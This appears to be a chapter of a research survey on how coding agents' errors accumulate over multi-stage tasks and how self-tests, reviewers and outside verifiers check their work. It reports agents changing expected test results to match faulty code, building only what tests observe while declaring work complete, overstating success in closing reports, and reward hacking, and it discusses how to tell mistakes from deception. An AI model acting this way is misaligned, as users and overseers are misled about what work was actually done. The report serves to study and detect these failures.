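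### FeatureArc: building on earlier mistakes

To see how errors accumulate, researchers can have an agent extend its own work and test the code after each stage. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 73 tasks drawn from the histories of 53 open-source projects. Each task develops one feature over 2 to 10 stages, 3.6 on average. In one example, the agent adds a command that starts a job, then adds a second that also waits for the job to finish, and later lets jobs accept files.

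The agent receives a written specification for one stage at a time, including the names and error messages that the tests require. It has up to four hours per stage. After each stage, hidden tests check both the new and the existing behaviour, but the agent does not see the results. It continues from its own code in the same session, whether or not that code is correct. At the end, another set of tests checks the whole feature.

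Wang and colleagues evaluated ten agents in October 2026. Nine ran in Claude Code, and the tenth, GPT-6 Astra, ran in Codex. The table shows four of the ten agents and the combined results.

| Agent | First stage passed | Whole feature passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.1% | 37.0% |
| Hunyuan 4 Preview | 60.3% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.1% | 17.8% |
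| All ten agents | 62.7% | 28.5% |

The first stage resembles an ordinary benchmark task, so an agent's score on such tasks greatly overstates its chance of finishing a whole feature. Agents completed 44.4% of two-stage features but only 1.5% of those with five or more stages. Checking only the last stage would also have overstated success, because a quarter of the runs that passed it failed the test of the whole feature.

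Agents got the new behaviour right 70.2% of the time immediately after a stage that passed, but only 22.6% of the time immediately after one that failed. Of the 525 runs with at least one failed stage, only 14 ended with a working feature.

Among agents that had passed every earlier stage, the pass rate stayed between about 67% and 78% from the second stage onwards, with no downward trend. This is roughly what Ord's constant failure rate would predict. But the runs that survive to later stages tend to involve stronger agents and easier features, which could hide a rising risk of failure.

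Agents seldom broke what already worked. Of the runs in which every stage passed the tests of its new behaviour, 7.3% failed the tests of the whole feature's new behaviour at the end. Most failed features had contained a mistake since the first or second stage.

### Harder features or inherited errors?

The gap between 70.2% and 22.6% does not prove that earlier mistakes cause later ones. A feature that is hard in its first stage is probably hard in its second, so failures would cluster even if every stage began with correct code.

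Wang and colleagues checked this by comparing agents on the same stage of the same feature, using 109 stages that some agents had reached after a pass and others after a failure. On average, 72.6% of agents got the new behaviour right after a pass, compared with 29.0% after a failure. The gap is still almost 44 points, so differences between features and stages explain little of it.

The gap also appears for each of the ten agents separately, so differences in ability between agents can't fully explain it. Hunyuan 4 Preview, for example, got the new behaviour right in 71.6% of stages after a pass and 22.5% after a failure. Neither this comparison nor the earlier one controls for the agent and the feature at once. An agent that is particularly bad at one kind of feature could fail two stages of it for the same reason, even if the faulty code from the first didn't cause the second failure.

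The researchers also looked for the causes of individual failures. Three language models examined each run's record, the hidden tests and the correct code, then decided the cause by majority vote. In 72.9% of failed later stages, they found that an error inherited from an earlier stage contributed to the failure. It was the whole cause in 47.1% and part of the cause in 25.9%. One researcher labelled a sample without seeing the models' answers and agreed with them in all 90 cases where both could judge.

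These results are good evidence that inherited errors explain more of the gap than difficulty does. A direct test would replace an agent's faulty code with a correct version before the next stage and measure how much its success rate rose. FeatureArc does not include that test, so the exact contribution of inherited errors is unknown.

### Errors left in the conversation

A failed stage in FeatureArc leaves behind faulty code and a conversation containing faulty reasoning, both of which could cause further mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues isolated the effect of errors in the conversation. They gave models a table pairing words with numbers and asked them to keep a running total of the numbers as new words arrived. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so a model that can do one step should be able to do them all.

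In one experiment, researchers altered a conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors the conversation contained, the more likely models were to get the next step wrong. Using a larger model did not solve this, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

Coding agents usually reason before they act, so they may be less affected than the models that answered immediately. They can also run code and read files, which the models in this experiment could not do. In FeatureArc, conversation length seems to matter less than earlier failures. Stages in which the harness had summarised the conversation differed by only 5 to 6 points from other stages with a similar number of tool calls. But this comparison covers only length and summarising, so it does not show how much harm the errors in a conversation do.

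### Declining code quality

Starting a new session removes the old conversation but not the old code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) divides 36 programming problems into 196 stages, and the agent starts each stage in a new session with only its previous code and a new specification. In one problem, the agent first writes a program that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later stages require support for other languages, searches based on code structure, and automatic corrections. An agent that wrote the first version only for Python may have to rewrite much of it.

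None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test in 14.8% of stages. Without the tests carried over from earlier stages, its score rises to 28.1%, so in nearly half of the stages where it met the new requirements, it failed an older one. The researchers had removed problems that leading agents could solve in one attempt. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so current models may score higher.

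The study tracked two signs of declining quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity in functions that have become too complicated, with many branching paths. For each function, the researchers calculated:

complexity = number of independent paths × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total that comes from functions with more than 10 paths. It rises when an agent keeps adding special cases to one function instead of dividing the work among several. In one problem, the main function in Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages.

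Erosion increased in 77% of the agents' attempts at a problem, and verbosity increased in 75.5%. By comparison, erosion increased in 53% of 473 human-maintained Python projects. Average erosion was 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the human projects. Orlanski and colleagues also report that erosion grew five times as fast per step in the agents' code, but this comparison is weaker because each agent step added a whole new set of requirements, while each human step was the interval between two sampled commits.

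The experiment does not support messy code as the main cause of later failures, though it is a plausible cause. The researchers tried two other sets of instructions, one listing bad habits to avoid and one requiring a written plan. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5.

| Instructions | Stages passing every test | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
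| Avoid the listed bad habits | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Write a plan first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 |

With the new instructions, the code became much cleaner, but fewer stages passed. Neither of the other two models tested passed more stages. The differences are small in absolute terms. The fall from 14.8% to 9.2%, for example, was from 29 stages to 18. The extra instructions may also have distracted the agents from getting the program right, which would hide any benefit from cleaner code. Most problems had only a few stages, and poor structure might do more harm in a project that continues for years.

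### Why inherited errors go unnoticed

In FeatureArc, agents noticed nothing wrong in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. Even Claude Opus 5.5 missed the earlier error 95.2% of the time. Agents also did little extra testing after a failure, since they had no sign that one had occurred. When they did notice an earlier failure, they could often repair it, and did so in 34 of 50 stages.

A passing self-test barely improved the odds that the new behaviour in an agent's code was correct. Agents ended 73.8% of all stages with a passing self-test, but the new behaviour was correct in only 52.7% of those stages, compared with 50.4% of stages overall. For Opus 5.5, it was correct in 68.6% of stages with a passing self-test, but the rate was almost the same when the final self-test failed. After a failed stage, only 24.5% of the stages with passing self-tests were correct, because agents rarely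 retested what they had built earlier.

Testing more of the specification helped somewhat. When the self-tests covered every requirement, 54.9% of stages were correct, compared with 42.1% when they covered only some. But an agent can still check the right feature against the wrong expected result. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the self-tests covered every requirement and passed but the hidden tests failed. In 34 of them, the specification explicitly stated the requirement the agent got wrong. In the other 26, the requirement followed from the specification or the existing code, so unfair hidden tests did not explain the failures.

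Agents also ignored warnings. In 321 of the 367 stages where the final self-test failed, the agent attributed the failure to something unrelated or to an older problem. The agent had run the same test on the code from the start of the stage, to confirm that the problem was already there, in only 23 of those 321 stages. In a later stage, even that check would not have shown that the agent didn't cause the problem, because the starting code included its own earlier work.

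## Why an agent's own pass verdict can be wrong

Suppose half of an agent's solutions are correct, and its self-tests pass on 95% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. With these invented rates, 1,000 solutions would divide like this:

| | Self-tests pass | Self-tests fail |
|---|---|---|
| 500 correct solutions | 475 | 25 |
| 500 wrong solutions | 300 | 200 |

Of the 775 solutions that pass, 475 are correct, so a pass raises the probability that a solution is correct only from 50% to 61%. A failure is stronger evidence, since it lowers that probability to 11% (25 of the 225 failing solutions are correct).

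Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer. In terms of odds:

odds of being correct after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of correct solutions ÷ pass rate of wrong solutions)

In this example, a solution is as likely to be correct as wrong before the agent checks it, so the odds are 1 to 1. The agent passes 95% of correct solutions and 60% of wrong ones. A pass therefore multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.60, raising them to 1.58 to 1, or a 61% chance that the solution is correct. The best way to make a pass more convincing is to catch more wrong solutions. Cutting the share of wrong solutions that pass from 60% to 10% would raise that chance to 90%, whereas passing every correct solution would raise it only to 62.5%.

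The agent's usual success rate also matters. If an agent gets 90% of its solutions right, a pass at the original rates would raise confidence in a solution only from 90% to 93%. Passing a second self-test with the same pass rates would raise the original 61% to 71% if the two tests missed errors independently. If they missed the same errors, confidence would stay at 61%.

### How often agents pass their tests and are still wrong

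In practice, an agent's pass verdict can be even less reliable than in this example. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 280 series of 20 requests based on the histories of 140 Python projects. The agents started each request in a new conversation, working from the code they had left after the previous request. Hidden tests scored every submission, but the agents never saw the results.

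The agents ran tests before 97% of their 55,487 submissions. Overall, 8.6% of submissions failed the hidden tests for their request, as did 8.3% of those that followed a passing test run. A passing run therefore multiplied the odds that a submission was correct by only about 1.04, compared with 1.58 in the invented example. Self-tests were almost as uninformative in FeatureArc, although agents there got only about half of the stages right.

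A failing self-test was also a weak sign that a submission would fail. Of the failed submissions, 59% followed a passing run, which implies that about 9% of the submissions without a passing run failed. This may be because many projects contain old tests that fail for unrelated reasons, and agents learn little from seeing them fail again.

An agent's own tests can improve its code and still be poor evidence that the finished code is correct. The agent fixes the errors its tests find, so the remaining errors are mostly ones those tests cannot find. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) compared writing code in a single reply with running and revising it. On the paper's engineering tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate rose from 32.9% to 65.9% when a simple harness let it test its code.

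Cuadron and Gupta sampled 300 failed and 300 accepted submissions by five models from an earlier version of their experiment. The last test run passed and the agent claimed success in 61.3% of the failed submissions and 49.7% of the accepted ones. If 8.6% of all submissions failed, as in the main experiment, an agent that saw a pass and claimed success would be right about 90% of the time, while 91% of all submissions would be accepted. This estimate is rough because it combines two sets of runs, and the models differ in how often they write a closing message at all.

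An agent that is right nine times in ten can still fail over a long series of requests. On average, the agents completed only 39% of the series without missing a request or breaking an earlier test. A higher share, 51%, passed every hidden test by the end, because agents sometimes repaired earlier faults while working on later requests.

Some of the recorded failures may be due to errors in the benchmark. A model wrote the request descriptions from the hidden tests, and another model later attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures to tests that were stricter than the description or conflicted with it. However, for 96% of the failed requests, at least one other model or attempt had passed, so most were possible.

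The agents left some of their errors unfixed because they did not know anything was wrong. When they received no message, they repaired 8% to 30% of newly failing tests during the next request, depending on the model. When they received a single message that verification had failed, with no details, they repaired 28% to 60%.

### Tests that cover too little

An agent can run a sound test and still miss the part of the program it broke. One of Cuadron and Gupta's examples comes from cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. In request 8, GPT-5.6 Sol added three labels that programmers could attach to a function to turn it into a command. Two of them also worked alone, naming the command after the function.

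Request 9 asked for a way to combine the labels on one function. In its new conversation, the agent looked for existing behaviour to preserve. It saw that the labels had appeared only in the latest commit and concluded that there was nothing to protect. It rewrote two of them so that they no longer created a command by themselves, tested the combination, and saw all 41 of the application's visible tests pass. It then reported that the work was complete. Two hidden tests from request 8 failed because those labels no longer worked alone.

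This kind of error was common. In 44% of the series that went wrong, the first failure included a test that had previously passed. In 38.5%, every test of the new request passed and only older behaviour broke. FeatureArc's agents rarely broke earlier work, perhaps because they continued in the same conversation and had fewer stages to complete.

Agents also test too few cases of the behaviour they are adding. Hamdi and colleagues studied this in finite element analysis, which calculates how an object bends or vibrates by dividing it into many small pieces. Six models each made five attempts at 17 programming tasks in two harnesses. They submitted code in 926 of the 1,020 runs, and 249 of those submissions failed the benchmark's checks. The researchers looked for weaknesses in how the agents had tested the failed code:

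| Weakness | Share of failed submissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests left out relevant cases or results | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a 3D program only on a regular cube, and it failed on distorted shapes |
| Tests checked only general properties | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 relied on checks such as symmetry, which a wrong program can also satisfy |
| Code and expected results shared an error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material property and used the same reading in both |
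| Agent changed the test or its reading of the result to fit the code | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected result with one that matched its faulty code |
| Agent changed the code after testing it | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna introduced an error after its tests had passed |
| Test allowed too large an error | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna's test would have passed if the object had not moved at all |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many submissions had several weaknesses. In 55% of them, the agent both omitted relevant cases and relied on general properties. These percentages do not measure how much each weakness raises the risk of failure, because the researchers did not analyse the successful submissions, in which agents may often have tested too little as well.

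The classification also relies on models. Three models labelled each failure, and a fourth chose the label in the 145 cases where theirs differed. The researchers helped define the categories by reading more than 20 runs, but some labels may still be wrong.

In the worst case, a check passes whether or not the agent has fixed the bug, so a pass doesn't change the odds that the bug is fixed. Gao found five examples in which an agent wrote a test script that used a simplified stand-in for part of the project. The scripts passed on the original faulty code, on the agent's patch and on the correct fix. Two of the five agents submitted their work after seeing the script pass, and the other three ran out of budget.

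An agent can catch a test that would pass even without its patch by running the test on the old code, where it should fail. SWE-bench applies the same requirement to its fail-to-pass tests. A test that meets this requirement can still cover too little. If it checks only one of several broken cases, it will fail on the old code and pass after a patch that fixes only that case.

### Code and tests that share a misunderstanding

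An agent has to interpret the request to calculate a test's expected result. If it uses the same wrong interpretation in the code and the test, the two will agree. In the table's example, Kimi K3 was writing a program for a metal that gets harder as it deforms. It misunderstood one of the numbers describing the metal, made the same mistake when calculating the expected result for its test, and got a pass. The program then failed four of the benchmark's five checks.

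Adding more tests of this kind would not have helped, because each new expected result would have contained the same error, even if the tests covered every line of code and many different inputs. The agent needed an expected result from another source, such as a worked example in the request or the output of an established program.

An agent can also start with an independent expected result and then discard it. In another task, Kimi K3 wrote a test with the correct answer. When its code gave a different number, it replaced the expected answer with a calculation that matched the code. Changing a test is sometimes right, because the test may be wrong, but the agent needs a reason based on the request, not just a mismatch with its own code.

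A model can be better at writing code than at testing it. Hamdi and colleagues also asked 15 models to write tests without running anything. A test succeeded only if it accepted a correct program and rejected all the faulty ones assigned to it. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct programs in 87.1% of its attempts, more than any other model, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. GPT-6 Astra had the highest test success rate, 82.6%, and wrote correct programs in 82.4% of its attempts. The experiment used prepared programs, so it does not directly measure how well models find errors in their own code.

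Rereading finished code is not a reliable substitute for testing it. Cuadron and Gupta asked each of ten models to review 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong, without saying which model had written them. The models were right 53% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. The GPT models were stricter but also rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones.

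### Meeting the check instead of the request

Even accurate tests can lead an agent away from what the user wanted if they measure only part of it. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to recreate an interactive data table as a reusable library for Angular, a web application framework. The agents had a complete working version written for another framework, so they could see exactly how the table should behave.

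The researchers scored the result with 222 tests that operated the table in a browser. These tests needed a page that displayed the table, so they ran on a small demonstration application. The agents were supposed to build the table in the library and have the demonstration use it, but in some runs they put the working code in the demonstration instead. All the tests could pass even when the library had no working table and a developer who installed it would not get what the user had requested.

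In June 2026, the researchers reported 18 runs with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. In some runs, the agents could run the tests and see the tests' names and results, but not their code. The researchers then checked whether the library really provided four features: selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation. The table gives the range of test scores out of 222 and the number of runs in which the library provided all four features.

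| Access to the tests | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 165–189; 3 of 3 | 148–173; 3 of 3 |
| Yes, with a warning that the tests were not the goal | 222; 3 of 3 | 161–222; 1 of 3 |
| Yes, without the warning | 222; 1 of 3 | 221–222; 0 of 3 |

Without the tests, the agents produced real but incomplete libraries. With the tests, nearly every score was perfect or one short of perfect, but in seven runs the library was missing at least one feature or the demonstration did not use it. The one GPT-5.5 run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them, and it delivered a real library. In another run, GPT-5.5 put everything in a single 1,758-line file and created no library folder, yet in its closing message it described the requested components and reported "222 passed".

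To check whether a demonstration used its library, the researchers replaced some of the library's functions with empty ones and reran the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed, so they did not depend on those functions. In a Claude run that had also passed all 29 originally, 12 failed after the change, which showed that the demonstration was using the library.

Access to the tests also changed how Claude checked its work. All three runs without access included 10 or 11 files of Claude's own tests, while none of the six with access did. This suggests that an outside test suite can replace an agent's self-tests instead of adding to them. The study covers only two models and one task, so it cannot show how often this happens elsewhere.

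### Reports that claim more than the records show

An agent's closing message can be wrong even when its tests and edits are sound. In a November 2026 study, Yang and colleagues classified 339 unfaithful claims, which were either false or unsupported by the agent's records. All came from conversations in which a user challenged the agent and the agent admitted the problem.

Agents overstated their success in 69.3% of the claims. In the largest group, 32.4% of all claims, the agent described something as complete when a required part was missing. In another 20.9%, it promised that the program would work under conditions the program did not handle. In 16.5%, it treated an intermediate result as proof of the final outcome. For example, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested its startup with an imitation of the program the plugin had to connect to. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent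 told the user that the plugin should start normally. When the user tried it with the real program, the plugin still hung.

Claims that misdescribed what the agent had done or observed were much less common, at 13.3%. The rest mostly gave faulty technical explanations or credited work to the wrong place or version. Agents in this sample therefore usually did real work but drew too strong a conclusion from it. The percentages cover only problems that a user noticed and the agent admitted, so errors that users rarely notice may be more common than they appear here.

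Some of these claims were false, while others went beyond the evidence. An agent makes a false claim if it says that a test passed when the log shows a failure. If it says that a program works on Windows after testing it only on Linux, the claim may be true, but the records do not support it.

A correct verdict can also come with an unreliable explanation. Gao gave two models recorded results from 16 checks and asked them to state the facts, give a verdict and claim no more than the results supported. The models returned 122 verdicts in 128 attempts, all of them correct, but 16 of those responses got facts wrong and another 11 claimed too much. That left 95 with neither error. The experiment was small, but it shows why researchers need to score reports separately from verdicts.

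Users lose time to false claims. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, resolving one took a median of three further user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent activity. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. These times exclude the user's own work between messages.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is passing a check without doing the work the check was meant to measure. It differs from an ordinary false pass because the agent's actions are aimed at the score. An agent that overlooks a case but still passes a weak test has produced an ordinary false pass by mistake.

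Training on test results can encourage reward hacking because the training uses only the score. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a task. One solves it properly, another passes without doing the work, and two fail. The average score is 0.5, so under the method described earlier each passing run gets an adjustment of +0.5. Training therefore makes both behaviours more likely by the same amount.

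Hard tasks can make this worse, because if one attempt passes dishonestly and every honest one fails, training reinforces only the dishonest attempt. The model could then learn to use the same approach on other tasks, depending on the rest of its training.

Scoring an agent with a model that reads its output creates a similar incentive. Yang and colleagues cite a case in which researchers trained a model to predict what an agent's tools would return. The model learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a model judge without making the predictions more accurate. The researchers think current training may also favour confident reports of completion, but they did not test this in coding agents.

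Ma and colleagues do not classify their result as reward hacking, because the browser tests were accurate and the agents produced the behaviour the tests measured. A broader definition could include it, since the tests were meant to help score a library and some agents passed them without delivering one. Published rates of reward hacking depend partly on which definition researchers use.

These rates also depend on whether researchers count attempts or only submitted work, and on how they detect cheating. On SWE-Marathon, a model reviewing the logs flagged suspicious actions in 13.8% of runs. METR found so many cheating attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not reliably measure the model's time horizon. Averaging rates from such different tests would not give a general rate for coding agents.

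ImpossibleBench, which Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini introduced in 2025, avoids some of the difficulty of judging logs. It takes tasks from existing coding benchmarks and changes their tests to contradict the written request. In the expenses program, for example, the request might require the shares to add up to the bill, while an altered test expects three shares of 3.33 from a bill of 10.00. No program can satisfy both. An honest agent would follow the request, point out the conflict and fail the test. The benchmark calculates:

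cheating rate = runs that pass the altered tests ÷ all runs on impossible tasks

When the tests contradict the written request, a pass shows that the agent did not follow the request, without anyone having to infer its intentions from its code. However, the agent might believe that the tests override the written description, so its instructions must say which to follow. The pass rate also describes behaviour when honest success is impossible. An agent that cheats on half of these tasks would not necessarily cheat on half of ordinary ones, where it can often pass by doing the work.

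### Mistakes, careless reports and deception

An agent that wrongly says its code works may have made a mistake, reported carelessly or tried to deceive the user. The message alone cannot show which.

To show that an agent was mistaken rather than misreporting its results, researchers need evidence that the work is wrong and that the agent's report matched what it had seen. Kimi K3's misreading of a material property meets both conditions. The benchmark showed that the program was wrong, but the agent's own tests had passed, and its code and tests used the same interpretation of the property. Nothing in the example suggests that the agent knew the correct interpretation.

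Detecting careless reporting requires comparing the agent's message with the log. In at least 43 of the 300 failed submissions that Cuadron and Gupta sampled, the agent's test output included a test that later failed in the hidden scoring, and the agent's last mention of that test still reported a failure. Gao describes another agent whose edit stopped the test program from starting. Neither requested test produced a result, but the agent still said they supported its fix.

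Researchers can identify this kind of error without knowing why the agent made it. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that compares each claim with the earlier conversation and tool records. It found 87% of the claims that people had labelled unfaithful, and 91% of its warnings were correct. When the researchers only asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of its warnings were correct. The records therefore often contain enough information to correct a report before the user relies on it.

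Showing deliberate deception requires stronger evidence, because the agent must have known that a claim was false and made it to mislead someone. A contradictory line in the log is not enough, because models can overlook or misread information, particularly in a long conversation. A later admission is not enough either. The agents in Yang and colleagues' cases admitted errors after users challenged them, often after rechecking the work, so they may not have known about the errors when they wrote the original reports.

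Better evidence of deception would be reasoning in which the agent acknowledges the truth and plans to hide it, followed by the false claim. Written reasoning can be incomplete or misleading, so researchers would also want an experiment. They could give the agent the same task and evidence and change only whether it expected someone to check its report. If it made more false claims when it expected no check, and its other answers showed that it knew the facts, deception would be a more plausible explanation.

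Ma and colleagues recorded behaviour that comes closer to deception than an ordinary testing error does. In one run, GPT-5.5 planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe" and later declared the component library complete, although three of the four features existed only in the demonstration. The plan shows that the agent deliberately limited its work to what the tests measured, but not that it knew its final description was false or wanted to mislead the user.

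## Checking the work independently of the agent

An outside check is useful if it catches faults that the agent's own tests miss. Suppose two checks each let through 30% of wrong programs. If their errors are independent, 9% of wrong programs (0.3 × 0.3) pass both checks. The figure stays at 30% if both checks miss the same programs, and adding more checks that also miss those programs does not lower it.

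Most pairs of checks fall somewhere between these extremes. If each lets through a share *m* of wrong programs, and *r* is the correlation between their errors:

share that both let through = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models acting as judges. At that correlation, the two checks in the example would let through about 13% of wrong programs instead of 9%. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies.

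Each added check can also reject correct work. If two independent checks each reject 10% of correct programs, 19% of correct programs fail at least one.

| Verifier | What it receives | What it can catch | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | The finished code | Wrong results in the cases tested | Cases with no test | Skilled time to write the tests |
| Reference program | The code, an established program and inputs for both | Differences in results | Faults that both programs share | Low if a suitable program exists |
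| Random inputs | The code and a rule its results must obey | Failures in cases nobody thought of | Faults that break no stated rule or affect very few inputs | Computing time |
| Inserted faults | A test suite and a working program | Weak tests | Gaps that the inserted faults don't touch | Many test runs |
| Second model | The request and the code | Errors it can find by reading or running the code | Code that looks right but isn't | A few cents per review, or less |
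| Human review | The change and knowledge of the project | Poor design, misread requests | Whatever the reviewer overlooks | Skilled time for every change |
| Formal proof | The code and an exact specification | Any violation of the specification | Requirements missing from the specification | Expert time to write the specification and the proof |

### Hidden tests, reference programs and random inputs

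People who write tests from the request interpret it independently of the agent, so they are less likely to repeat the agent's mistakes. Hiding the tests from the agent also prevents it from building only what the tests check. But the tests can be wrong, as some in SWE-bench are, and they cover only the cases their writers chose.

Comparing an agent's program with a reference program means nobody has to work out the expected results by hand. Carlini used GCC as the reference to find faults in his agents' compiler. The method doesn't work for a new product that has no reference, and it can reject a program that differs from the reference in a way the user would accept.

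In property-based testing, someone states a rule once and a program generates inputs to try it on. For the expenses program, the rule could be that the shares always add up to the bill. The agent's first patch breaks this rule for about a third of all bills split three ways, so ten random bills would miss the fault only about 2% of the time. In general, if a fault affects a share *f* of inputs:

chance that *n* random inputs miss it = (1 − f)^n

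If the fault affects one input in a million, a test with 10,000 random inputs will miss it 99% of the time. No number of inputs would expose the patch that charges one club member 1.33 and everyone else 0.33, because its shares add up to the total.

### Inserting faults to measure a test suite

Mutation testing measures how good a test suite is by putting known faults into a working program:

mutation score = inserted faults that make at least one test fail ÷ all inserted faults

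Tests that also fail on the correct program do not count, since a test that always fails would otherwise get full marks.

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) used this method on test suites that agents wrote from a specification, without seeing the program. It covers 165 command-line applications from ProgramBench, with an average of 74 faulty versions of each. Every faulty version breaks one requirement, and the existing test suite catches all of them, so a perfect score is possible. The researchers also had the same models write the programs.

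| Model | Inserted faults caught | Tests that pass on the correct program | Existing tests that the model's own program passes | Cost per test suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 |
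| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

The best models wrote mostly correct tests, but too few that would catch faults. In one application, a search command had to accept several files, and a faulty version ignored the second file. Opus 5 caught the fault by testing with two files, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested with only one and missed it. Sol's test suites were about 80% smaller than the existing suites, and Opus 5's were 9% smaller.

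Giving Sol a working copy of each program raised the share of its tests that were correct from 94.4% to 98.4%, but barely raised its mutation score, from 37.7% to 38.1%. Sol could use the copy to find the right result for any input, but it still had to choose inputs that would expose a fault.

Combining test suites from different models also added little. Opus 5's suites caught 54% of the faults, and adding Sol's and Gemini's raised this to 59%. If the three models' misses had been independent, the combined suites would have caught about 82%. The models may share weaknesses, but some faults are also hard for any test writer to find.

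These scores may understate how well the suites would catch real faults. The inserted faults were deliberately narrow, and 73% cause only one test in the existing suite to fail. On the other hand, the specifications were unusually detailed. When Sol worked from the developers' own documentation for 30 of the applications, its score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%.

### When agents write the verifier

A verifier must also accept correct programs that differ from the one its author had in mind. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 291 tasks from 13 Python projects. The agent receives one written requirement and a program meant to satisfy it, then writes checks and the inputs to run them on. The researchers run these checks on the correct program, a faulty version that breaks the requirement but passes the project's own tests, and valid alternatives that differ only in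 code the requirement does not cover. They call a verifier faithful if it rejects the faulty version and accepts all the others.

| Agent | Faulty version rejected | Some correct version rejected | Faithful | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 in OpenCode | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% | $1.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% | $0.74 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% | $1.79 |
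| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% | $0.43 |

The agents often treated details of the program they saw as requirements. On 100 of the tasks, the researchers showed them the faulty version instead of the correct one, without telling them it was faulty. The share of faithful verifiers fell by 19 to 31 percentage points, with the largest drop for Opus 5, from 52% to 21%. Opus 5's checks also rejected the original correct program on 31% of the tasks, up from 4%. An agent that writes tests after writing its own code runs the same risk of treating its mistakes as requirements.

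In October 2026, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, gave agents a task and its environment but no solution, and asked for a program that could judge any solution. Only 47 of the 222 tasks are code repairs. The others involve calling tools correctly or changing records in simulated services, such as a bank's. The researchers ran each verifier on hidden cases, 4,993 in total, which include several valid solutions per task, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool the verifier. They calculated:

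score = % of valid solutions accepted + % of invalid solutions rejected − 100

A verifier that always gives the same answer scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. The 19 models tested in the same harness scored from 10.6 to 62.1, and GPT-6 Astra scored highest. The best result in any harness was 66.2, for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

The models' verifiers rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. On the code repairs, they accepted 40% of valid solutions on average. The high rejection rates are partly misleading because many verifiers rejected everything. In the records the researchers analysed from nine models, these verifiers caused 88% to 96% of the false rejections.

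Agents could test their verifiers before submitting them, but Yin and colleagues studied 16 cases in which a self-tested verifier still rejected valid solutions. In eight of these, the agent's self-tests used only solutions that the faulty condition allowed. For a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, two verifiers banned changes to a folder that a valid fix could change. The agents' sample fixes were in other folders, so the self-tests passed, but the verifiers then rejected all four valid solutions. The researchers call this confirmatory self-testing, because the agent confirms that its chosen solution passes but does not test the verifier's other conditions.

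In the other eight cases, the agent submitted the verifier without ever getting a valid solution to pass it. The researchers chose all 16 cases to explain known failures, so the cases do not show how common either problem is. The researchers suggest tracing every condition back to the instructions and trying a valid solution that differs from the expected one, but they haven't tested whether this helps.

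### A second model as reviewer

The ten models that Cuadron and Gupta tested as reviewers were barely better than chance at telling correct code from wrong code. Claude models did somewhat better on 90 Django patches in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, November 2026). All 90 patches had passed SWE-bench Verified, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly for failing the stronger SWE-ABS tests. The Claude models could run code but had no internet access. The "effort" in the title is a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers.

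| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 67% | 6% | 4.4 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 45% | 6% | 12.0 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low | 65% | 6% | 2.3 cents |
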